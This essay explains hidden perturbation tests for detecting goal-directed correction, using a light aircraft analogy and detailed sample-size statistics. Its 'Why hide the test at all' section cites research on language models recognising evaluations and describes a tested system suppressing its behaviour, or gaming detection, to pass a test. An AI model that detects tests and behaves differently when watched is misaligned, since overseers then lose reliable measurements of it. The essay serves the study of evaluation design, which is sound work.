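# Detecting corrective responses with hidden, noise-sized perturbations: statistical power and its limits

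## What the test does and what has to stay hidden

A perturbation test checks whether a system steers towards a goal by pushing it slightly off course and measuring whether it comes back. In the hidden version, the pushes are small enough to pass for disturbances that the system meets anyway. Suppose a light aircraft has flown roughly north for half an hour, and nobody on the ground can see whether a pilot is holding the heading or the cockpit is empty and the wind happens to have left the nose pointing north. The tester wants to learn whether anyone is flying the aircraft, but doesn't want to give any pilot a reason to suspect a test. The tester can use a radio to move a small tab on the tail, which turns the nose by a fraction of a degree.

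### The model and its symbols

The tested system is the aircraft together with whatever flies it. Each minute, gusts turn the aircraft's nose left or right by a random angle with standard deviation σ, for example 2 degrees. This is the natural noise. The standard deviation measures spread, and because the noise in this model is Gaussian (bell-shaped), about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average. Each minute the tester also adds a perturbation, a random push with average zero and standard deviation a, whose sign and size only the tester knows. If a = 0.4 degrees, the power ratio ε = a²/σ² is 0.04, which means that the perturbations add 4% to the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the disturbances reaching the aircraft.

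A pilot who holds the heading turns the nose back. The correction gain g is the fraction of a disturbance that the tested system cancels, here within the following minute: 0 is no correction and 1 is full correction. Write pᵢ for the perturbation in minute i and yᵢ for the change of heading over the minute after it. Then

yᵢ = −g·pᵢ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the response noise, with standard deviation r. It collects everything in the response that the known perturbation does not explain: the new minute's gusts, the pilot's corrections of earlier gusts, the pilot's unsteady hand. Levison (1985), writing on how to measure human operators of control systems, uses the word "remnant" for the parts of a response that the input signal cannot account for.

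For a pilot with g = 0.5, the gusts alone bring r to about 2.3 degrees, so setting r equal to σ is a reasonable but slightly optimistic approximation. The pilot's correction to a typical push is 0.2 degrees, less than a tenth of r. The tester can therefore learn almost nothing from a single push and has to average over many.

### Why a push tells more than an outcome

The aircraft's final heading alone can't reliably show whether a pilot steered it, although it would be simpler to check. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimisation in general by counting the possible outcomes at least as good as the actual one, dividing by the number of all outcomes, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives a score in bits. An aircraft that finishes within 1 degree of north has hit a target 2 degrees wide out of 360, so it scores about 7.5 bits, whether a pilot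 held it there or the gusts happened to cancel. An unsteered aircraft that starts out pointing north has a spread of 10 degrees after 25 minutes, and it ends within 1 degree of north about 8% of the time. With a pilot of gain 0.5, it does so about a third of the time. One such ending is therefore roughly four times as likely with this pilot as without one, which is some evidence of steering but far from enough to rule out luck.

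Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, face the same difficulty with bacteria that swim towards food. In one or two dimensions, even a random walker eventually reaches the goal unless boundaries or repelling forces keep it away. They therefore measure persistence, the tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation, by counting only movement towards the goal beyond what chance would produce.

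Watching the whole path helps, though less than one might hope. If the nose swings left and then comes back, a pilot may have corrected it, or the wind may have shifted and shifted back by itself. More flights average out luck, but they do not average out a wind with a habit of reversing. Random perturbations deal with this because the tester draws them from a random number generator, so that no pattern in the wind can line up with them except by accident. Multiply each response by the push that came before it and average the products over many minutes. The response noise has no relation to the pushes and drops out in the long run, which leaves

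average of pᵢ·yᵢ → −g·a²

and dividing by −a² gives the gain. The tester needs no record of the wind, and need not even know which heading the pilot prefers. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) makes the general case for psychology, with an argument from system identification, the branch of engineering that infers the properties of an unknown system from its responses to designed inputs. Psychologists who regard behaviour as the control of perceived quantities have long had a version of their own, the Test for the Controlled Variable.

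A positive gain does not prove that there is a pilot, because a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Lee and McShea recall that the philosopher Ernest Nagel declined to call the ball goal-directed because it has no internal parts that respond to one another. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, asks instead whether the system draws on an energy source to hold a variable at a set value. Cruise control uses energy to hold a car's speed against wind and gradients, but a nail keeps a board in place without an energy source.

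Under the stricter test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room fails this test, unless one counts its designers, who would have built a different thermostat had they known. The thermostat and the ball both pass a plain push test, which measures correction. The useful comparison is therefore between the suspect aircraft's gain and its gain with an empty cockpit, when the tail fin may still do some straightening.

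### Three kinds of secrecy

Two neighbouring fields also hide signals in noise, and it is easy to borrow their results without noticing that they keep a different secret.

Covert sensing hides the fact that anyone is probing. *On Covert Quantum Sensing and the Benefits of Entanglement* (Tahmasbi and Bloch, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary secrecy, which protects a signal's content but not necessarily its presence. Radar is the standard example, since the pulse that finds the target also reveals the radar. A stronger probe measures better but is easier to detect. *Covertness as a resource constraint in quantum target sensing* (2026) includes this trade-off in its definition of the problem, and *Fundamental limits of quantum-secure covert optical sensing* (2017) derives a square-root law for what sensing can achieve while staying hidden.

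The strict assumptions in this field are worth copying. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) assumes that the adversary knows the prober's entire strategy and has to work out only whether the prober is using it. It also requires that any reading a probe can cause could have occurred without one. Otherwise a single reading could reveal the probing, as a sudden swing of 15 degrees in still air would to the pilot.

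Control engineers who use secret excitation hide less. In *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), the device that drives a machine adds a random signal to its commands to catch a sensor that reports false measurements. Everyone knows that the signal exists and what distribution it comes from, and only its values are secret. That is enough because an honest report must carry traces of those values, which a forger does not know.

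A hidden perturbation test has a third arrangement. In covert sensing, the adversary is a bystander that the probe would ideally never reach. Here, the system being measured is also the one that might discover the test, and it has to detect each deviation in order to correct it. A push too small to register, or one inside the range that an autopilot ignores, produces no correction and wastes a minute of the test. The tester therefore leaves the deviation and its size visible, and hides only the fact that somebody caused part of it on purpose.

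That secret looks easier to keep, since a pilot expects the heading to wander. But the pilot must have no other way to tell a push from a gust. A wind gauge in the cockpit would spoil the test, because the pilot could notice turns that had no matching wind. The tester should therefore introduce the pushes by the same route as the natural noise where possible.

The tester could try using the gusts themselves instead of adding pushes. Tahmasbi and Bloch note that purely passive sensing would automatically be covert. For the aircraft, though, it would require an independent measurement of every gust, which the tester usually lacks, and winds that reverse on their own would again be a problem.

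### Why hide the test at all

An open test would be far easier to run, since the tester could push as hard as the aircraft allows, but a pilot who knows about the test can take their hands off the controls until it ends. The aircraft drifts for an hour, the measured gain is zero, and the pilot then turns back to north, having lost very little by the deception.

There is already some evidence for this concern in language models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models sort 746 transcripts into evaluations and real use. The models' AUROC scores, which give the probability of ranking a random evaluation above a random piece of real use, were between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The models were asked directly, so these scores don't show how often they make the distinction unprompted. But a model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning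 it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the newer of two successive versions of Claude Opus recognised evaluations more often when asked (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction between evaluations and real use in the internal activity of all six models it examined.

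Recognising a test seems to change a model's behaviour, but unevenly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports from earlier work that artificially raising or lowering a model's awareness of a test shifts its safety-relevant behaviour, by amounts and in directions that differ between models. A tester therefore has no fixed factor by which to correct the measured gain for awareness. All of this work concerns whole test scenarios rather than noise-sized perturbations, so it gives a reason to hide the perturbations but does not show whether hiding them works.

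Suppose the pilot suspects a test and wants to pass it, but sees only the sum of pushes and gusts and cannot tell them apart. The best estimate of the push's share in any deviation is a²/(a² + σ²), just under 4% in the example, which doesn't help the pilot decide which deviations to leave uncorrected. A cleverer rule doesn't help much either. If each minute's deviation is independent of the others and all the noise is Gaussian, any rule that depends only on the total deviation shows the same gain on the perturbations as on the total. A pilot who ignores every deviation below 2 degrees and fully corrects the rest lowers the measured gain only from 1 to about 0.8, because the large deviations account for most of the variance and include pushes too.

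The main reason to hide the perturbations is that a system that cannot recognise them can conceal its steering only by giving up some of it. To bring the measured gain down to zero, the pilot must on average stop reducing the natural deviations too. Its heading then has a spread of 10 degrees after 25 minutes, whereas a pilot with a gain of 0.5 would have kept it to 2.3. This assumes that the tester records the right response and that the pilot has no outside clue, such as the wind gauge or a known schedule of test days.

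### Two tests at once

The test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is finding a correction where there is none, as when an empty aircraft's gusts happen to run against the pushes for an hour. A miss is failing to find a correction that exists. The tester fixes the acceptable false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the significance level, in advance, often at 5%. Statistical power is the probability of finding a correction of a stated gain when it exists, or 1 minus the probability of a miss. The gain has to be stated because a test that rarely misses a gain of 0.9 may nearly always miss one of 0.1. If the power at g = 0.5 is only 10%, the test will miss nine out of ten pilots who correct with that gain, so finding no correction is very weak evidence that the cockpit is empty.

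Meanwhile the tested system may be running a test of its own on the same disturbances.

| | Tester's test | Tested system's test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does anything cancel the perturbations? | Is anyone adding perturbations to the natural noise? |
| Evidence | The responses, and the sign and size of every push | The total deviations, and past experience of the natural noise |
| False alarm | The tester reports a pilot in an empty cockpit | The pilot suspects a test when there is only wind |
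| Miss | The tester overlooks a pilot | The pilot takes the pushes for wind |

Lo and Bloch score the watcher by adding its false-alarm and miss probabilities. Guessing gives a sum of 1, however often the guesser suspects a test. For example, a pilot who always suspects a test never misses one but always raises a false alarm. A pilot with 30% false alarms and 40% misses has a sum of 0.7, which beats guessing by 0.3. The concealment limit η is the largest such margin the tester will allow for the best detection test the tested system could run.

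The tester has a list of every push and can check whether the responses oppose them, while the pilot can see only a slightly wider scatter, with a standard deviation of 2.04 degrees instead of 2. Doubling a doubles the size of the corrections in the data but quadruples the extra variance that might reveal the test to the pilot.

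## What to record and what counts as a correction

The tester has to decide what to measure before deciding how large a perturbation to apply. The better the pilot, the less a perturbation shows in the heading, even though heading is the obvious thing to measure.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

The Test for the Controlled Variable comes from perceptual control theory, William Powers's account of behaviour as the control of perceptions. Carey, Huddy and Griffiths (2019), in *To Mix or Not To Mix*, describe the test as a loop: guess what a person is controlling, disturb it, and see whether the person removes the effect. *When causation does not imply correlation* adds a search for the action that does the removing. For the aircraft, the steps are:

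1. Guess the variable. The pilot might be holding a compass heading, or keeping a distant mountain in the middle of the windscreen.
2. Disturb it. The tester moves the tab on the tail, having checked beforehand that the tab really turns the nose.
3. Compare the movement with what the disturbance alone would cause. If pushes of 0.4 degrees leave the heading only 0.1 degrees off on average, something has removed three quarters of their effect.
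4. Find the action that cancels it. If the rudder tends to move against the pushes, it is a good candidate.

If the pushes keep their full effect, the guess was probably wrong and the tester tries another variable. Each new guess adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per guess, a tester who tries five unrelated variables in an empty aircraft will wrongly detect a pilot about 23% of the time, so any success is worth confirming on fresh data.

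The tab shifts both the compass reading and the view of the mountain, so a correction doesn't show which one the pilot is controlling. To find out, the tester needs a disturbance that affects only one, such as a small magnet beside the compass. A pilot who follows the compass will then turn the aircraft, unlike one who follows the mountain.

People who only watch someone act often misidentify the variable that person is controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen through one end of a knotted rubber band. One of them, the volunteer, was told to keep the knot over a dot. Whenever the other person's pen moved, the volunteer had to move theirs the opposite way, so it traced an elaborate mirrored pattern while the knot stayed near the dot. None of the 102 people in the first study guessed the instruction, and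 many thought the volunteer was drawing something. In an online study, 26 of 203 new viewers (13%) guessed correctly. Telling people to watch the knot made almost no difference, as 5 of 40 succeeded, compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen.

All of these viewers judged the same 32-second video, so the figures don't measure how often people misread intentions in general. But the video is a good warning for testers, because the most eye-catching part of the behaviour was a by-product of the disturbances. Willett and colleagues also built a simple control model that reproduced the volunteer's pen movements with a correlation of 0.98. It fitted best when its target was slightly to one side of the dot. The volunteer was looking at the board from an angle and had kept the knot where it *appeared* to cover the dot, so even the people who gave the instruction were slightly wrong about the variable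 being controlled.

### Why the heading hides the correction

Kennaway simulated a controller that works almost perfectly. Write P for the controlled variable, D for the disturbance, O for the controller's action and R for its target. The action and the disturbance add up, so P = O + D, and the controller changes its action in proportion to the remaining error:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

With k = 100, the controller removes most of a sudden disturbance in about a hundredth of a second. The simulated disturbance changed much more slowly, over about a second, and the target stayed at zero. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

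| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Controlled variable and action | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and action | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 could be chance, so neither direct link is detectable. The controlled variable varied only about a twenty-third as much as the disturbance, as it should under a good controller. An introduction to perceptual control theory in The Psychologist predicts that when someone controls a perception well, there will be no reliable statistical relationship between the input and the output.

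The 0.002 has a mathematical explanation. Since R is zero, P is proportional to the rate at which O changes. For any quantity x that starts and ends a run at the same value, the product of x and its rate of change averages out to zero, because

∫ x·(dx/dt) dt = ½(x²_end − x²_start) = 0

Over a long run, the correlation between this controller's action and the error that drives it vanishes, no matter how strongly one causes the other. A tester who looks for a pilot by comparing the rudder's position with the current heading could therefore miss a very good one, and should compare the rudder with the pushes instead.

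Suppose the tester can record only the heading. Let zᵢ be the total change of heading from just before a push to the end of the following minute. Then

zᵢ = (1 − g)·pᵢ + noise

The slope of z against p is 1 in an empty aircraft with no passive return and 0 with a perfect pilot. The evidence for a pilot is therefore a slope below 1, whereas experimenters usually test whether a slope differs from 0. A slope of 0 could also mean that the tab has jammed, so the tester has to check the tab in step 2. The test for missing movement also needs an accurate figure for how far each push would turn the nose by itself. If the tab turns the nose by only 80% of the angle the tester assumes, the slope in an empty aircraft is 0.8, which gives a false gain of 0.2.

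The response yᵢ from the basic model is safer in this respect, because it starts after the push has turned the nose. A tab that delivers 80% of the intended push then makes a gain of 0.5 look like 0.4, but it can't make a gain appear where there is none. But yᵢ works only if the first reading comes before the correction. Kennaway's controller would have finished correcting by then, so yᵢ would miss the correction.

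Recording the rudder avoids both problems and also reduces noise. For the pilot with g = 0.5, most of the 2.3 degrees of response noise in yᵢ comes from the gusts of the following minute. The rudder's movement, expressed as the turn it is meant to produce, doesn't include those gusts, so its response noise is about 1.2 degrees if the pilot has a steady hand and the tester can read the rudder accurately. The number of pushes needed rises with the square of the response noise, as the next section shows, so recording the rudder cuts that number to about a quarter. The practical rule is to record the action where possible and otherwise to test for missing movement.

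### What unknown disturbances do to the correlations

So far the simulated experimenter has known the whole disturbance, which a tester never does. In another simulation, Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part with 90% of the variance and an unmeasured part with 10%. With the whole disturbance known, the action plus the disturbance equals the controlled variable, so the correlation between that sum and the controlled variable is 1. With only the measured part in the sum, the correlation dropped to 0.13. It fell so far because the unmeasured part had a standard deviation of 0.32, while the controlled variable moved by only 0.05. Better control reduces that movement and so lowers the correlation further.

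The correlation between the action and the *measured* disturbance remained strong, at −0.947. A hidden perturbation test relies on this correlation. If a controller cancels everything, its action is the exact negative of the whole disturbance. The correlation between the action and any independent part of the disturbance is then minus the square root of that part's share of the variance. A share of 90% gives −0.95, which matches the simulation. In the aircraft example, the tester knows only the pushes, which make up just under 4% of the variance, so even a perfect pilot with a perfectly recorded rudder would show a correlation of about −0.2. For the pilot with g = 0.5, it is about −0.17 if the tester records the rudder and −0.09 if the tester records the change of heading. These correlations are small, but they stay the same as the data accumulate, while chance correlations shrink.

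Taking readings more often doesn't reduce chance correlations much. Kennaway's runs had a million time steps, and a million independent readings would have produced chance correlations of about 0.001. The actual figure was 0.023, roughly what 1,900 independent readings would give, because the disturbances hardly changed from one step to the next. Similarly, a tester who films the rudder at a thousand frames a second still gets data on only one push per minute.

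### The size and speed of the pushes

Kennaway points out that the test works only if the controller can handle the size and speed of the disturbance. Too strong a push overwhelms the controller, and its behavior in an emergency may be quite different from how it normally works. Carey and colleagues similarly warn that too disturbing a question would get in the way of an interview version of the test, in which the question serves as the disturbance and the interviewer notes whether the person pushes back. Noise-sized pushes are unlikely to overwhelm the controller.

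The speed of the pushes is easier to get wrong. Kennaway also ran the simulations with a controller that took about a second to respond and disturbances that varied over a tenth of a second. In some of these runs, the controller's action no longer correlated with anything else. Similarly, if the tester flicked the tail tab left and right every second, the pushes would mostly cancel each other before the pilot responded. The tester should hold each push long enough for a response and measure over a period that suits the system.

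That period is often unknown. A pilot who takes three minutes to bring the nose back will show only part of the correction in the first minute. Because the pushes are independent, the tester can compare each push with the responses one, two and three minutes later without mixing up the effects of different pushes. It is best to fix the list of delays in advance, as with the list of variables, because each extra delay is another chance to mistake random variation for a correction.

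### Returns that need no pilot

The ball in a bowl and the aircraft's tail fin are examples of passive return, the main rival explanation for an apparent correction. A neural network can also return passively when its later layers damp a small error introduced earlier, as experiments on language models illustrate below.

Kennaway gives one way to tell the ball from a controller. Under a constant force, the ball settles a little way up the side of the bowl, while the controller in the first simulation keeps adjusting its action until the error is gone. So a full return against a constant push is good evidence of active control. An incomplete return proves little, because another of Kennaway's controllers, whose action is proportional to the error, also leaves a small permanent error, much as a very steep bowl would.

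Mean reversion, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones, can mislead the tester in two ways. The first is statistical. If the compass has a random reading error of 1 degree, a reading that is too far left will usually be followed by one further right. A tester who compares each minute's recorded swing with the next minute's will therefore find a gain of about 0.16 even in an empty cockpit with no passive return. This false gain disappears when the tester compares the responses with the random pushes instead. The second is physical. The fin straightens the aircraft after a push as well as after a gust, so randomising the pushes doesn't remove its effect.

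Comparing the result with a flight with an empty cockpit does help. Let g₀ be the gain on that flight, measured on the same aircraft in similar air. The tester then checks whether g − g₀, rather than g, is above zero. If such a flight is impossible, a value of g₀ measured on a similar aircraft or calculated from the design may be good enough. For a system that can't be emptied, such as a person, the tester can apply comparable pushes to a variable that the person has no apparent reason to control. This comparison is weaker because the two variables may differ in how strongly they return by themselves.

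Testing against a baseline gain g₀ instead of zero takes more pushes. If g = 0.5 and g₀ = 0.1, the effect to detect shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. The number of pushes needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so the test needs 1.56 times as many even if the tester knows g₀ exactly. If the tester has to estimate g₀ with equally small pushes, the random errors of the two estimates add up. Each estimate then needs twice that number of pushes, for a total of about 6 times what a test against zero would need. If the fin alone gave a gain of 0.4, the remaining effect would be only 0.1, and the test would need 25 times as many pushes as a test against zero, even with an exact baseline.

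The cockpit is empty during the baseline test, so the pushes don't need to be hidden. The tester can use pushes of 2 degrees instead of 0.4, which cuts the variance of the estimate of g₀ by a factor of 25. If the baseline test and the test on the suspect aircraft use the same number of pushes, uncertainty about g₀ then adds about 4% to the number needed on the suspect aircraft, instead of doubling it. This assumes that passive return removes the same fraction of a large push as of a small one, which is reasonable for a fin at small angles but wrong for a ball that sticks to the bowl until the push is hard enough.

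The baseline also has to match the suspect aircraft in everything except the steering. The tail resists yaw less when the rudder floats freely than when somebody holds it still. A passenger who rests both feet on the pedals without trying to control the heading could therefore raise g above g₀. To rule this out, the tester needs to clamp the rudder during the baseline flight.

### What a correction proves

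Suppose that g is clearly above g₀ and the baseline is sound. Whether this shows that the aircraft is pursuing a goal depends on what a goal is, and researchers disagree about that.

Willett and colleagues define intentional behaviour as control, meaning acting to bring a variable to a chosen state and keep it there against disturbances. On this view, a pilot who holds the heading intends to hold it, so a test that detects the control also detects the intention. The definition is clear and easy to test, but it also covers a simple autopilot.

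Kenton and colleagues' stricter test, which the thermostat failed, requires the policy itself to adapt, so a correction alone is not enough. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenters change this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn the change, the mouse starts going left. They regard such adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence because it separates effects that a system is trying to bring about from effects that it merely happens to have. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

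Hidden pushes cannot provide evidence of adaptation. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that the agent knows about before it settles on a policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge, and only the first kind can reveal adaptation. A noise-sized push is the second kind, because the pilot reacts to the deviation with the same policy as before. To test for adaptation, one could reverse the rudder cables, so that the left pedal turns the nose right. A pilot would learn to use the other pedal, while a simple autopilot would steer further and further off course. But the pilot would not mistake reversed controls for wind, so this test could not be hidden. A rudder that turned the nose 10% less than usual would be easier to hide, but a controller like the one in Kennaway's first simulation would move the rudder further without changing its policy, so the result would be ambiguous.

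Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a test measures only how well a system fits the model the observer has chosen for it. One of their arguments is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the pilot may want to fly north, reach an airport to the north, or please an instructor. All three goals produce the same corrections to small pushes, so the test can't distinguish them, however many pushes it uses.

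Another of their cases is less of a problem for a perturbation test with a baseline. They imagine a mouse next to a black hole that swallows it whichever way it runs, so random movement looks the same as a determined effort to reach the hole. A stone would also end up in the hole, so the mouse's gain would be no higher than the baseline.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a position in between. They object that the method of Kenton and colleagues gives only a yes or no and needs a person to label the variables. Their own measure is graded. It is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. With two options, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that does so 80%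 of the time scores 0.19. The score depends on the chosen variables, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that the experimenter measured the wrong ones. Similarly, a low gain could mean that the pilot is holding something other than the heading.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is strong against the word "goal" but much weaker against the gain itself. A tester has to choose a variable, a kind of push and a response time, but once those are fixed, two testers who disagree completely about goals should measure the same gain, apart from random error. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer instead to observe systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, which is close to what a perturbation test measures.

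How much the disagreement matters depends on what the tester wants to predict. The tester can use g − g₀ to predict whether something will keep bringing the aircraft back to north in ordinary wind, whether that is a pilot or an autopilot. But the gain is of little use for predicting what the aircraft will do when a storm blocks the way north. An autopilot would fly into the storm, while a pilot heading for an airport would probably fly around it, even if both had corrected every small push in the same way.

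## How many perturbations are needed

The tester has to detect a correction in the data before drawing conclusions from it. We assume for now that the pilot isn't looking for signs of a test, so noise is the only obstacle. The tester applies n pushes, one a minute, and checks whether the responses oppose them more than chance would explain.

### The sample-size formula

The tester plots each response yᵢ against the push pᵢ that came before it and fits a straight line. Minus the slope of that line is the estimated gain:

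ĝ = −Σpᵢyᵢ / Σpᵢ²

Putting the basic model, yᵢ = −g·pᵢ + eᵢ, into this expression gives

ĝ = g − Σpᵢeᵢ / Σpᵢ²

so the estimate is the true gain plus an error. Each product pᵢeᵢ averages zero and has a standard deviation of a·r. The sum of n such products has a standard deviation of a·r·√n, and the sum of the squared pushes is about n·a². Dividing the first by the second gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate:

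standard error = r / (a·√n)

In an empty cockpit with no passive return, the estimates scatter around zero. The tester reports a pilot only if ĝ is more than z_α standard errors above zero, where α is the false-alarm rate and z_α is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645. The test is one-sided because only a positive gain counts as a correction.

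With a pilot in the cockpit, the estimates scatter around g instead. If g were exactly at the tester's cut-off, half of the estimates would fall below it and the power would be 50%. For more power, g has to be a further z_β standard errors above the cut-off, where β is the probability of a miss. For 80% power, β is 20% and z_β is 0.842. Therefore g must equal (z_α + z_β) standard errors, and solving for n gives

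n = (z_α + z_β)²·r² / (g²·a²)

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide for people who run field experiments, gives a formula for comparing a treated group with a control group. If every push is either +a or −a, the tester is comparing two groups whose average responses differ by 2·g·a. EGAP's formula then gives the same n as the formula above, provided the tester uses a one-sided significance level instead of a two-sided one.

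Suppose r = σ and g = 0.5. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the square of the sum of the two z values is 6.18. If a = 0.3σ, which is 0.6 degrees for the aircraft, the tester needs 6.18 / (0.25 × 0.09) = 275 pushes, or a little over four and a half hours of flying. If a = 0.1σ, the tester needs 2,473 pushes, or 41 hours. The table also gives the counts for weaker pilots.

| Correction gain | a = 0.3σ | a = 0.2σ | a = 0.1σ |
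|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 275 | 618 | 2,473 |
| 0.25 | 1,099 | 2,473 | 9,892 |
| 0.1 | 6,870 | 15,456 | 61,826 |

These figures are calculations from the model, not measurements. They depend on the pushes only through n·a², the total variance the tester adds. For g = 0.5, this total has to reach about 25σ², and 25 pushes the size of a typical gust give the same power as 2,473 pushes a tenth of that size. Larger pushes are much harder to hide, however, so the tester can't simply choose a large a.

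Stricter error rates increase the required number of pushes less than smaller pushes do. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises z_α to 3.09 and the required number of pushes at a = 0.1σ from 2,473 to 6,184, so false alarms become fifty times rarer with two and a half times as many pushes. Raising the power from 80% to 90% at a 5% false-alarm rate requires about 39% more pushes. EGAP notes that many disciplines have settled on 80% power but advises researchers to check that they can accept the remaining risk of a miss.

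### Choosing the gain to test for

To use the formula, the tester has to assume a value for the gain, which is the very thing being tested. EGAP advises trying a range of values to see how much the answer changes, and here it changes a lot. A test with 275 pushes has 80% power against a gain of 0.5, but 34% against a gain of 0.25 and only 13% against a gain of 0.1.

The heading record can narrow the range of gains to test for. In the model, a pilot with gain g holds the heading to a long-run spread of σ/√(2g − g²), measured before each correction. That is 2.3 degrees for g = 0.5 and 4.6 degrees for g = 0.1. If the heading has kept to a spread of 2.3 degrees for many hours, any pilot responsible for this must have a gain of about 0.5, so the tester has no reason to run a test large enough to detect a gain of 0.1. The record can't show that a pilot is responsible for the spread.

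A test that is too short can mislead as well as waste time. Suppose the tester flies for one hour with pushes of 0.4 degrees (a = 0.2σ). The standard error is 0.65 and the power against g = 0.5 is 19%. The tester detects a pilot only if the estimate exceeds 1.06, so whenever the test succeeds, the estimate is more than twice the true gain, and a pilot who corrects half of each deviation appears to overcorrect. EGAP warns that negative results from a weak study are hard to interpret and that positive results probably exaggerate the effect. A tester who checks the data as they come in can often stop before reaching n, but only with a test designed for repeated checks.

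### What goes into the response noise

Even a perfect compass would not reduce r to zero, because r includes the pilot's reactions to gusts. The tester cannot measure these gusts and so cannot subtract those reactions.

For the change of heading, the model gives

r² = 2σ² / (2 − g)

Part of r², equal to σ², comes from the gusts of the following minute. The rest, g·σ²/(2 − g), comes from the pilot's reactions to earlier gusts. A pilot with g = 0.5 has r² = 1.33σ², so the number of pushes needed is a third higher than the table shows, or 824 instead of 618 at a = 0.2σ. For a perfect pilot (g = 1), r² is 2σ², because the corrections add as much variance as the gusts do. Stronger steering still takes fewer pushes to detect, because the g² in the denominator grows faster than r².

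The tester can remove some of this noise by recording more variables. In EGAP's simulated study of the effect of education on income, age and gender together explain about two thirds of the variance in income, and controlling for them makes a sample of 500 people as informative as 1,500 in a plain comparison. For the aircraft, the useful variable is the heading just before each push. Adding it to the regression removes the pilot's reactions to earlier gusts, so r falls back to σ and the count returns from 824 to 618. The regression's constant term accounts for the pilot's preferred heading.

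Recording the rudder instead of the heading cuts the number of pushes needed from 824 to 206, and the testing time from almost fourteen hours to about three and a half. Recording both can in principle reduce the number further, until the pilot's unsteady hand becomes the main source of noise.

### Variation that more pushes don't remove

The formula treats g as fixed, but a person's g may vary. In *Reliability of System Identification Techniques to Assess Standing Balance in Healthy Elderly*, Pasma, Engelhart and colleagues (2016) tested twelve healthy people aged 70 or over as they stood, using four disturbances at once. The floor tilted, the scene in front of them rotated, and two rods pushed and pulled them at the hip and the shoulder. Each trial lasted just over two minutes. The researchers used the responses to estimate 25 parameters, such as how strongly a person reacts to floor tilt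 and how long the reaction takes.

Even with these open and quite strong disturbances, short tests gave inconsistent results. When Pasma and colleagues averaged two trials on each of three days, 15 of the 25 parameters had moderate or excellent reliability. They calculated that excellent reliability in a single day would take at least seven trials, and even that would be enough for only 7 of the 25. This standard is stricter than a tester needs, because a reliable parameter has to distinguish one healthy person from another, while the tester only has to detect whether there is any correction. But their analysis separates variation between trials from variation between days, which the formula for n combines. Adding trials on the same day reduces only the error from the first, so a tester needs more days to reduce the error from the second.

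Suppose a pilot's gain averages 0.5 but differs from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single flight with thousands of pushes measures that day's gain precisely but leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 about the pilot's usual gain. Ten such flights reduce that uncertainty to about 0.06. EGAP likewise advises that in experiments on villages or school classes, 100 groups of 10 people are better than 10 groups of 100. If the tester only wants to know whether somebody is flying today, one long flight is enough.

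Pasma and colleagues also found a systematic difference between the first and second trials, and concluded that participants need a training session. A tester can't offer one without revealing the test, but can partly make up for this by dropping the first few minutes of data. This works only if the pilot adapts to the extra disturbances that quickly.

### When pushes and noise both drift

The formula also counts every push as a separate piece of evidence. That overstates the evidence if the pushes and the response noise both change slowly. Suppose the pushes happen to lean left for ten minutes while a steady crosswind turns the nose to the right. In the data, that single coincidence would look like ten corrections in a row.

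Haas, Goswami and von Luxburg (2022), in *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction*, deal with this problem in climate records, where researchers look for links between the weather in distant places. Let α and β now stand for the correlation of each of two series with its own value one step earlier. For estimating the correlation between the series, n observations are then worth only

n / (1 + 2αβ/(1 − αβ))

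independent ones. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces this kind of correction back to the statistician Bartlett in 1935. If both correlations are 0.9, the divisor is 9.5, so the data carry about a tenth of the information they seem to. The tester who needed 275 pushes now needs about 2,620, and the flight takes 44 hours instead of less than five.

The loss depends on the product αβ. If either series is independent from step to step, the product is zero and there is no loss, however slowly the other series drifts. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (Cliff, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) states the same rule for series in general. So 275 pushes are still enough in a wind whose gusts correlate at 0.9, as long as the tester draws a fresh random push every minute.

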